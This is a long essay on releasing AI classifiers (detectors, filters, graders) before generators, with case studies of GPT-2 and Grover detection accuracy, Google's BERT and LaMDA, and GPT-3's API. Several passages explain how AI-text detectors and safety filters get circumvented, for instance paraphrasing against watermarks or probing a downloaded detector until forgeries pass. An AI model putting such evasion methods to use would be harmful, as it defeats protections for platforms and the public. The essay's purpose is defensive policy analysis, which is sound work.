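# Releasing classifiers before generators as a way to make AI deployment safer

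## What it means to release classifiers before generators, and why it might help

A classifier, also called a discriminative model, is an AI model that takes in content and returns a label or a score. A spam filter is a classifier that labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A generator produces something new, such as text, an image, sound, video, computer code or the design of a molecule. ChatGPT is a generator because it writes new sentences in response to a person's request. The distinction lies in what the finished system returns, because the same underlying network can serve in both roles. For example, a large language model works as a classifier if its developer sets it up to answer only "yes" or "no".

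Generators can produce fake news articles, cloned voices and instructions for making weapons. One proposal for limiting the harm is for developers to release classifiers, which judge content, before generators, which produce it, so that some protection is already in place when the generators are released. How much this helps depends on the kind of classifier and on what "release" means in practice.

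### Detectors, filters and graders

A detector estimates whether a machine produced a given item. A teacher might run one essay through it, and a social network might run every post. A filter blocks or flags harmful content, whether a person or a machine wrote it, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or an answer that contains one. A grader scores how good an output is. Developers use graders to compare models and to train generators to produce outputs that score well. A grader used for training is called a reward model. Unlike releasing a detector or a filter, releasing a good grader gives other developers a tool for making generators.

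Two rates describe how well a classifier works: the true positive rate, which is the share of the items sought that it catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector with rates of 90% and 5% checks 1,000 student essays, 100 of them machine-written. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 human-written essays, so a third of the accused students are innocent. If only 20 of the essays were machine-written, the same detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag 49, so most of the accused students would be innocent. With a stricter threshold, the detector would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more machine-written essays.

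### Four practices that are easily confused

In the strict sense, "classifiers first" means that a developer publishes a classifier while holding back the generator it is meant to guard against. Outsiders then get a head start equal to the time between the two releases.

Releasing a classifier and its generator on the same day gives the classifier no head start. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, proposed making simultaneous release a legal duty. An organization would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its model's output before releasing the model to the public, and then offer the detector free of charge. The proposal puts the duty on the developer because output carries fewer telltale patterns as generators improve, so a dependable detector needs the developer's help. The developer might add a watermark, a hidden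 signal that a matching detector can read, or keep a private log of everything the model has produced and search it for matches.

In another arrangement, the developer keeps the classifier private, runs it as a filter on its own servers, and releases the generator only once the filter works. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards can include filters as well as other measures.

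Early access for defenders means giving selected organizations a powerful general model, rather than a classifier, before everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave such a model to organizations securing their own software in 2026. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this approach "differential access" and describes three versions for cybersecurity. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, give vetted defenders managed access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few. The argument for including defenders even in the strictest version is that defenders who obey the rules would otherwise go without, while attackers may steal a model, build their own, or use an open one slightly behind the best.

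Because of these differences, a filter's success on a company's own servers, where the company can watch for attacks and repair it, is weak evidence that a published detector will hold up when anyone can probe it at home.

Models can also be released to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted generators announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The level of access largely determines whether a developer can keep a filter in place.

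| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example, as first released | Can the developer enforce a filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen | There is no outside use to filter |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or more restricted versions first | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on the form each stage takes |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
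| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The model's weights (its learned numbers), but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | No, users can disable it |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No, users can disable it |

The last two levels are what people usually mean by open weights. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written by a coalition of companies and civil society groups, asks developers of open models to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. It also acknowledges that after an open release, the original developer effectively can't shut down the systems others build.

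No AI developer appears to have announced "classifiers first" as a general policy. The strategy described here combines practices that companies and researchers arrived at separately.

### The case for going first

The main argument for releasing a classifier first is that it gives platforms time to prepare. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes an "access ratchet", meaning that once a technology has become easy to use, nobody can generally take it away. If a company publishes a generator's weights in January and a good detector appears in July, the detector cannot undo any harm done in between, and the company cannot recall the weights. Holding the generator until July would let platforms install the detector and their staff learn what its scores mean.

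How much the extra time helps depends on what defenders can do with it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared AI with computer security, where researchers customarily warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. This works because the maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits instead. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They also suggested that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those preferentially, which is close to releasing classifiers first.

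A second argument is that people who did not build the filters need to test them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with a safety filter that mainly stopped sexual images and did little about violence and gore, according to Solaiman. Blocking sensitive topics can also exclude whole identity groups. Outsiders who had the filter some months earlier could have reported such faults while they were still easy to fix, but they could also have used the time to work out how to get round it. Solaiman advises that controls are most effective when they are released together with the system. That is a good reason not to add them late, but it doesn't favour releasing them six months early over releasing them on the same day.

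Judging content also usually seems less harmful than producing it. Nobody can post a spam score as propaganda, for example. But a classifier can harm a student by wrongly flagging their work as cheating. And a model that accurately recognizes dangerous things contains information about what makes them dangerous, which someone may be able to use to create them.

### Staged release and differential technology development

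Staged release means releasing smaller or more restricted versions of a model first and giving wider access later. OpenAI released four sizes of the text generator GPT-2 this way over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the delay was meant to allow time to analyse the risks as the models grew and to let others adapt. Releasing classifiers before generators is also meant to let others adapt, but its stages are different kinds of model rather than different sizes of one.

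The broader idea dates to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, but that people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. They should therefore slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, with an exception for work by countries one trusts. This matters here because a model does not necessarily favour defence just because it is a classifier.

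In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg divides protective technologies into three groups. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorized use. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy can. A filter inside a chatbot is a safety technology, and a detector on a social network is a defensive one. A classifier could also be a substitute when a company uses it to meet a need by ranking existing documents instead of writing new ones.

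Sandberg also notes that a protective tool is politically easier than a ban, because it needs only one willing funder or developer, while a ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate. The approach works best when the tool acts directly on the problem and improves on existing techniques. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, which include most of today's generators, because their effects are hard to predict.

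Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Differential technology development* that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes" possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept that conclusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about relying on defence, because containing the misuse of widely available AI would require defences to succeed in every domain where a weapon of mass destruction is possible, and some future weapons may be far easier to build than to stop. It allows that faster defensive work could still avert some risks. The case for releasing classifiers first therefore has to be made separately for each hazard.

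### Four questions

Shevlane and Dafoe ask what a publication gives attackers, what it gives defenders, and what each would have had anyway. Their framework, adapted to classifiers, gives four questions to ask about any release.

1. Could the classifier be ready in time? A filter for dangerous chemistry can learn from existing text about chemistry. A detector usually needs samples from the generator, and a watermark detector has nothing to read until the generator is running, so for some designs a public head start is worth little. Solaiman observed that safety tools in general lag behind the systems they address. Plans also slip in the other direction: Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

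2. Did anyone use it? Sandberg recalls that the American military resisted the locks on its own nuclear weapons for years, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. For the faked telephone voice, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a detector would have to listen in on calls, consume a lot of computing power and sometimes flag ordinary conversations. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that making a system available is only part of giving access to it, because people also need the resources to run it, an interface they can manage and a result that is useful to them.

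3. Did it work on the generators people actually met? Transfer is the term for how well a classifier trained on one generator's output works on another's. A developer's detector may do well on that developer's own model and poorly on a rival's, and the rival's may be the one that forgers prefer. Forgers also adapt. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that running a text through paraphrasing software is quite effective against watermarks.

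4. Did it help anyone build or misuse a generator? Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, state the problem for detectors: the more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can circumvent it. Someone who downloads the whole model can test forgeries against it in private until one passes. Someone who can only send queries learns less, and someone who doesn't know the detector exists learns nothing. Wide access is nevertheless what journalists and fact-checkers need. Leibowicz and colleagues add that one of the main methods of making synthetic media trains a generator to defeat a detector, so detectors are also raw material. Ovadya and Whittlestone name a related difficulty, the "composition problem", in which two harmless-looking pieces of research combine into something harmful.

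A classifier does little extra damage on the fourth count if attackers would soon have built the same thing themselves. The benefit can be smaller for the same reason, since large platforms employ many AI researchers and a company that already has a good detector gains little from another.

### An illustration of the break-even point

The following figures are invented. A generator does 10 units of harm a month for 10 months, after which some other change ends the problem, so the total is 100. A classifier prevents 30% of the harm, which leaves 7 units a month and 70 in all. Now suppose that releasing the classifier also helps other groups, and that comparable generators appear *d* months earlier than they would have. The harm then lasts 10 + *d* months, and the release has made matters worse if

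7 × (10 + *d*) > 100, or *d* > 10 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 4.3 months.

If a classifier prevents a share *p* of the harm over a period of *T* months, its release can bring generators forward by *T* × *p* / (1 − *p*) months before the gain disappears. When *T* is 10, this break-even point is 10 months for a classifier that prevents half the harm, but only about five weeks for one that prevents a tenth.

The share of harm prevented depends as much on how widely platforms use the classifier as on its accuracy. A classifier with a true positive rate of 60% prevents 30% of the harm if platforms carrying half of the material run it and block everything it catches. If those platforms carry only a quarter of the material, the share falls to 15% and the break-even point to 1.8 months. If the classifier fails on the generators that arrive early, each extra month adds the full 10 units of harm, and the break-even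 point falls from the original 4.3 months to 3. These estimates exclude the harm from false positives.

The calculation so far compares releasing a classifier with having none. But a developer deciding on the order of release is choosing between an early classifier and one released the same day as the generator, which would also prevent some of the harm. Suppose a same-day classifier would prevent 20% of the harm, a head start would raise this to 30%, and only the early release would speed up other groups. The head start then prevents an extra 80 units of harm, and releasing the classifier first does more harm than good if it brings comparable generators forward by more than about 1.4 months.

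## GPT-2 and Grover, 2019: could a detector be ready before the text generator?

GPT-2 is a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It continues a passage by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, and can write a page or more of fairly coherent prose this way. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It published only a much smaller version at first and released the rest over the following nine months.

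| Month in 2019 | Generator released | Help with detection released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | None |
| May | 355M | Sample texts from all four sizes, and code for a simple detector |
| August | 774M | Research findings |
| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | A trained detector |

The first three dates come from a timeline OpenAI published in August. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the last release on 5 November. OpenAI's earliest posts called the three smaller models 117M, 345M and 762M.

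Anyone could therefore study the largest model's output six months before they could run the model. OpenAI released the trained detector only when it released the largest model. It had been sharing the two largest models with selected research partners since May, and by August these partners included Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

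OpenAI could delay only its own model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a version of the largest size. In mid-September a team in Seattle put Grover online, a different generator with the same architecture and number of parameters as the largest GPT-2. The samples therefore came out at most about four months before a public generator of that size.

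### A simple detector, six months early

The May dataset held about 250,000 generated texts for each of eight settings, along with some of the human-written web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Each setting paired one of four model sizes with one of two ways of choosing the next word. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. "Temperature 1" sampling draws a word according to the unmodified probabilities, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one. "Top-k 40" sampling draws only from the 40 most likely words, which usually gives tidier text.

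Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI wrote the code for the simple detector that went out with the samples. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives more weight to those that appear in few documents, and uses a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to learn which counts point to a machine. It takes no account of grammar or meaning. Its accuracy, the share of texts it labelled correctly, was nevertheless quite high:

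| Size of GPT-2 | Temperature 1 | Top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Larger models were harder to detect. From the smallest model to the largest, detection accuracy fell by 14 points at temperature 1 but by only 4 with top-k sampling. Clark and colleagues explained that excluding unlikely words leaves too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, which a detector that counts words can pick up. The sampling setting, a routine choice for the person running the generator, therefore changed accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

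Accuracy was also lower on short texts, by about 15% at 500 characters. Twitter posts were even shorter, with a limit of 280 characters at the time.

Accuracy fell furthest when the researchers fine-tuned the largest model, training it a little more on Amazon reviews. Accuracy on top-k samples dropped from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of that drop came from the reviews being short, and the other half, some 11 points, came from the change in the model's style. Nobody could have prepared for this change using the May samples, which came only from unmodified models. Once a generator's weights are public, users can make any number of modified versions, so early access to the developer's samples helps people prepare only for the original model.

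Still, a rough detector could be ready in time, because OpenAI had the finished generator in-house and needed only to run it and save the output. Any developer that delays a release can do the same.

### The trained detector

OpenAI built its stronger detector on RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers had published in July 2019. RoBERTa learns by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of each gap, and is poorly suited to writing long passages. OpenAI trained it further to tell the largest GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and reported a detection rate of about 95% for that output. It also found that a detector was more reliable when trained on text generated with several sampling methods instead of one.

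OpenAI did not consider 95% accuracy high enough to use the detector alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as who posted a text and when. In August it had estimated that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

False positives add up quickly on a large platform. If a social network checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right about 95% of the human-written posts would wrongly flag 49,500. At 99.9% it would wrongly flag 990, and at 99.99% it would wrongly flag 99.

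OpenAI could perhaps have published this detector a month or two before the model, because the samples had existed since May and RoBERTa since July. An earlier release would have given outsiders time to find the detector's faults, but it would not have closed the gap between 95% and 99.9%.

### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a generator of news articles, to study how to detect machine-written articles. They thought that withholding generators made people less safe.

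GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, which makes it hard to steer. Grover treats an article as five fields: the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. During training, the researchers split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict the second group from the first, so it learned to produce any field from any of the others. A user can enter a headline and a newspaper's web address, get an article in that newspaper's style, and then have Grover make up an author. The researchers trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Collecting the data cost about $10,000, and training the largest of the three models for two weeks cost another $25,000.

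Paid raters gave articles from known propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and the score rose to 2.42 when Grover rewrote the articles.

To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers took a copy of the model saved earlier in the same training run. They trained it to classify whole articles as human-written or machine-written, based on its internal state at the end of each article. The training set had 5,000 articles of each kind. They kept the number small because a platform that shuts down a propaganda site has only that site's articles to train a detector on. They trained other detectors on the same examples, including GPT-2 and BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and then tested all of them on 8,000 further articles. Guessing would have scored 50%.

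| Detector | Accuracy on text from Grover 1.5B | Grover 355M | Grover 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText (word counts) 11M | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

In their summary, Zellers and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for Grover as a detector and 73% for the best other detector, although the best other score against the largest generator in their final table is 70.1%. They concluded that releasing generators is "critical" because, without them, defenders would have little recourse against an attacker who had built one.

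Much of that gap came from model size. The best Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters, while none of the others it was compared with had more than 355 million. Among detectors of about the same size, Grover scored 79.5% and GPT-2 scored 70.1%. That 9.4-point difference accounts for less than half of the gap between 70.1% and 91.6%.

The team's release plan was more cautious than its conclusion. In June 2019 it published the code and the two smaller models, and it shared the largest only with research groups that applied, eventually more than 30. In September it stopped requiring applications, reasoning that several other large generators were already public and that restricting access would no longer prevent much harm.

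Zellers defended the June release in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient. He argued that existing generators were too clumsy to do much damage without a lot of human labour, and that a serious propagandist could afford to train a bigger one. He also thought that researchers needed the weights to study attacks properly, and that an online demonstration would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of research on defences. He was less happy with the vetting, which took a lot of time and followed rules his own team had invented. Though a leading advocate of releasing generators, he wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage the "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses".

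Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

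### Does a detector need the generator?

If Zellers and colleagues were right, nobody could really release text classifiers before text generators, because the best classifier would be a generator with a small addition. The project's website, *Grover* (2019), warned that strong detectors of machine-written disinformation will also be strong generators of it. Publishing such a detector would give people most of what they need to generate fake news. A developer could still run the detector on its own servers and let outsiders submit texts, but those outsiders would depend on the developer to keep the service going.

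By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues found, in OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text more accurately than a GPT-2 model of equal size did after similar training. A model that only judges text can read in both directions, which helps it detect machine-written text without making it better at writing. A developer can therefore publish it without publishing a generator. Solaiman and colleagues also objected that releasing a generator helps people who want to misuse it as well as people who want to detect its text.

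Clark and colleagues had tried a more direct way of using a generator to detect its own text. They used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each text was and set a cut-off between human and machine. On top-k samples, this method recognized GPT-2's text 81.8% of the time, while the word counter scored at least 92.7%. The smallest GPT-2, public since February, detected the largest model's text as well as the largest model did. These results are weaker evidence against Grover than they may appear, because the Grover team trained its detector on examples and this method involved no such training. Its score also fell less than the word counter's on the fine-tuned model's reviews, to 76.2% against 70.2%.

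One likely reason the two teams got opposite results is the number of training examples. The detectors compared with Grover were trained on 5,000 machine-written articles, while OpenAI had about 250,000 samples for each setting. A detector closely related to the generator needs few examples because it already captures much of what the generator's text looks like, but a less closely related detector can become as accurate with enough of them. When Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on more examples, its accuracy also rose, to as much as 98%. RoBERTa was also a stronger model than the BERT that lost to Grover.

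The Grover results suggest that being a generator does little to make a model a better detector. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover and also writes from left to right, but it did only about as well as BERT at catching Grover's articles. It scored 70.1% against BERT's 68.0% on text from the largest Grover, and 77.2% against 78.9% on text from the middle one. Grover's advantage seems to have come from learning from the same news articles, in the same training run, as the generator it was judging.

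In practice, defenders need either a model closely related to the generator or a large supply of its output. The output is much safer to release because sample texts cannot generate a fake article about a new subject. Two million of them are still enough to train a fairly good detector. OpenAI's May dataset is therefore a better precedent for releasing classifiers first than the detector it published in November. The main limitation is that the samples don't include text from the modified versions of the generator that users will make later, so Zellers had a case for giving researchers the weights.

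### When only weaker generators are available

If a developer doesn't publish samples, outsiders can only train a detector on text from earlier generators. Solaiman and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection. They trained twelve versions of the RoBERTa detector, one for each combination of the four GPT-2 sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each version on text from all twelve combinations. The third method, nucleus sampling, picks each word from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

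With nucleus sampling, a detector trained on the smallest model's text was about 79% accurate on the largest model's text, compared with about 96% when the training and test text came from the same model. OpenAI concluded that training on larger models' output makes a detector more accurate and robust, and expected detection to become harder as generators grew.

Zellers and colleagues found something similar in a test closer to a platform's real position. They assumed that a defender had between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover and could generate unlimited articles with the next-largest version. A detector trained on only the few articles from the largest model was right around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When the defender added enough articles from the weaker model to bring the total to 5,000, accuracy rose to around 78%, which still left the detector wrong about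 one time in five.

Anyone who builds a detector before seeing the generator it will face is in this position. A company might train a detector on every public model in January and release it well before a much stronger generator comes out in July. If the 2019 results are typical, the detector's accuracy will drop when the new generator appears, and the figures in its documentation will be out of date just as people start to rely on it.

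But a detector can stay accurate on text from a generator it was not trained on. The Grover detector, trained only on Grover's articles, also recognized news articles by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on the largest GPT-2 was nearly as accurate on modern open models as classifiers trained on those models.

The paper's explanation is that the usual ways of choosing the next word, in old and new generators alike, exclude unlikely words that human writers occasionally use. Zellers and colleagues had worked out in 2019 why this leaves a trace. Suppose a human writer's next word falls within the likeliest 90% at each step with a probability of 0.9. The probability that this happens for *n* words in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for 50 words and less than 0.003% for 100. A program using nucleus sampling at 90%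 always stays within that range. This difference grows with length, which explains why long texts are easier to classify than short ones. The trace comes from the sampling method rather than any one model, which would explain why a detector trained on one generator can also work on another.

Other recent results vary widely. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested them on text from five open models that were not used in training. On the same kind of question, the RoBERTa detector had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. But in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. *Simplex-Optimized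 Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell almost to chance on text from unfamiliar model families.

A change in the kind of text can reduce a detector's accuracy more than a change of generator. In *Explaining Generalization*, detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles. *DetectRL-X* (2026) gives figures that show how this can happen. It scores texts by how predictable they are, with values closer to zero meaning more predictable. Machine-written text averages about −1.90, human academic writing −2.44, and human web writing −2.08. A detector tuned on academic writing might put its cut-off at −2.17, halfway between the first two averages, and would then label a typical human web page as machine-written.

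A detector released early therefore has a reasonable chance of recognizing a new generator's text if that text is the kind of writing the detector was trained on. Nobody can be sure until the generator exists, so the developer still has to test the detector on the new model's output before anyone relies on it.

### What happened to misuse

By the end of the staged release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company added that it could not know of every threat.

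OpenAI's partners showed that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Detectors had low accuracy on this propaganda, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. At Cornell, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, the 774M model 6.72 and the 355M model 6.07. OpenAI was more willing to release the largest model because its text was only slightly more credible than the 774M model's.

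Since OpenAI found no harm from the smaller models, we can't tell from the release whether the head start prevented any. Nine months of warning may have deterred propagandists, but it is at least as likely that they didn't find GPT-2 useful enough. Zellers had said that both generators wrote too badly and needed too much supervision to be much use to propagandists.

There is also little sign that platforms used the time to prepare. By August, several research groups outside OpenAI's partnerships were working on detection, MIT Technology Review reported. But in its updates of May, August and November, OpenAI named no social network or publisher that had installed a detector. Zellers and colleagues had suggested that platforms scan news articles as users upload them, as YouTube scans videos for pornography, and have people check the results in case the software flagged real news.

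OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help adversaries evade detection, but released it anyway to support research. The extra harm was probably small, because anyone with the skill to exploit the detector could have trained a similar one from the May samples. A large platform could have done the same, so it gained little from the published detector, which was not accurate enough to use alone. Microsoft Azure still offers the smaller version on its *RoBERTa base OpenAI Detector* page, which says it is meant only for recognizing GPT-2's output. OpenAI next published a text detector in 2023, when the generator was already in public use.

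## Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2023: search and classification before open-ended chat

In October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, Google added BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, to its search engine. Google used the model to judge text that other people had written, and did not release a general chatbot to the public until March 2023. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in June 2020. For more than two years, it favoured customers who wanted the model for narrow tasks over those who wanted it for open-ended writing.

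Both histories look like "classifiers first" in practice. Whether they support the strategy depends on why the companies chose this order and whether the early classifiers protected anyone from the later generators.

### BERT in Search

Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was using BERT in search, starting with English-language searches in the United States, as Abril reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (2019). BERT processes each word of a query in relation to the words before and after it. Google's post *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system did not account for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans travelling to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten searches in US English. It also used the model to choose featured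 snippets, the short passages from web pages that it shows prominently among the results.

In both jobs BERT works as a classifier, because it scores existing text and writes nothing. It still makes mistakes. For the query "what state is south of Nebraska", its best guess was a community called "South Nebraska". But a searcher who gets a poor result can see its source and try the next one. A chatbot would state the same mistake in its own words, possibly with no source to check.

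BERT in Search is a good example of a substitute, a safer technology that meets the same need. For more than three years, people who wanted an answer from Google got a ranked list of pages instead of a newly written reply. BERT was not a head start in the strict sense, because a model that ranks web pages does not guard against a chatbot.

Google probably did more for defenders by publishing BERT itself in 2018. Facebook's researchers developed RoBERTa from it, and OpenAI used RoBERTa to build its detector for GPT-2 text. Google had presented BERT as a way for anyone to train a question-answering system, so the benefit to defenders seems to have been unintended.

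### From LaMDA to Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021. In *LaMDA*, the company said the model could talk freely about "a seemingly endless number of topics". It also warned that such models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse a model even if its developer has vetted the training text. 9to5Google reported at the time that LaMDA was not in any product, although Google hoped to use it in Search, its voice assistant and its office software.

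By January 2022 LaMDA had its own filter. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a single network of up to 137 billion parameters that Google had trained both to write replies and to judge them. For each turn of a conversation:

1. The model writes several candidate replies.
2. It predicts a safety score for each one, and the system discards those that score too low. Unsafe replies include violent content, slurs and hateful stereotypes.
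3. It scores the remaining replies on whether they make sense, are specific to the conversation and are interesting.
4. The system sends the reply with the best of these scores.

Cheng and Thoppilan then had people rate LaMDA's replies alongside replies written by humans. Larger versions were not noticeably safer than smaller ones until Google trained them further on rated examples. Even then, LaMDA remained below human level on both safety and "groundedness", the share of replies making factual claims that an authoritative source could support. The researchers had made both tests especially difficult, and they called the work very early.

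Google had a working filter for LaMDA's replies a year before it announced a public chatbot. Publishing the filter would also have released the generator, much as with the Grover detector, because the same network generated and filtered the replies. The filter might have been of little use to anyone else, since it was trained to rate LaMDA's replies.

The first public trials, in August 2022, restricted what people could do. Google offered three demonstrations of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. One allowed open conversation, but only about dogs, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). Google planned to admit people in small groups from a waiting list. It warned them that LaMDA might still produce inaccurate or inappropriate content, the Washington Examiner reported in *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*.

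On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. He said in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) that trusted testers would get it first and the public would get it within weeks.

### Why Google waited, and why it stopped

Part of this order can be explained by when the technology was ready, without reference to safety. Google had BERT in 2018 but had no good chatbot to release in 2019. Meena, the chatbot that led to LaMDA, appeared only in 2020.

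The delay from 2021 to 2023 is harder to explain. Google publicly cited risk and accuracy. In December 2022 James Manyika, its senior vice president of technology and society, spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). But Pichai announced Bard less than six weeks after Curry's article, when Google had not solved the accuracy problem. In April, with Bard already public, Pichai said that no one in the field had solved "hallucination", in which language models make up facts, and that whether anyone could was a matter of intense debate (Murray, 2023). Google had added a button that let people check Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

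By the time Google launched, it faced new competition. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had become very popular. Concern about safety and accuracy may well explain why Google waited, but it can't explain the timing of the launch.

Reputation is difficult to separate from safety, because a chatbot that insults people harms both them and the company. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. This fear was reasonable, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had begun making racist statements soon after its release in August 2022. In February 2023, Google advertised Bard with an answer that contained a factual error about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

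Cost mattered too, though the evidence is thinner. Google launched Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, and The Stack quoted Pichai explaining that it needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Meyer (2023) wrote in April that Pichai should reassure people that Google's reluctance to put a chatbot into Search was not simply about cost or a lack of strategy. This shows that observers suspected cost was a factor, but not that it was decisive. Google had also accepted the expense of running BERT in Search, which was high enough that it used its specialized AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

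### GPT-3: reviewing each application

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most companies to run, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off access.

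Safety was one of several motives. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and traces the API to an internal research tool from early 2020. One staff member recalled that colleagues soon realized the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the staff member said the companies' agreement gave OpenAI some incentive to make money.

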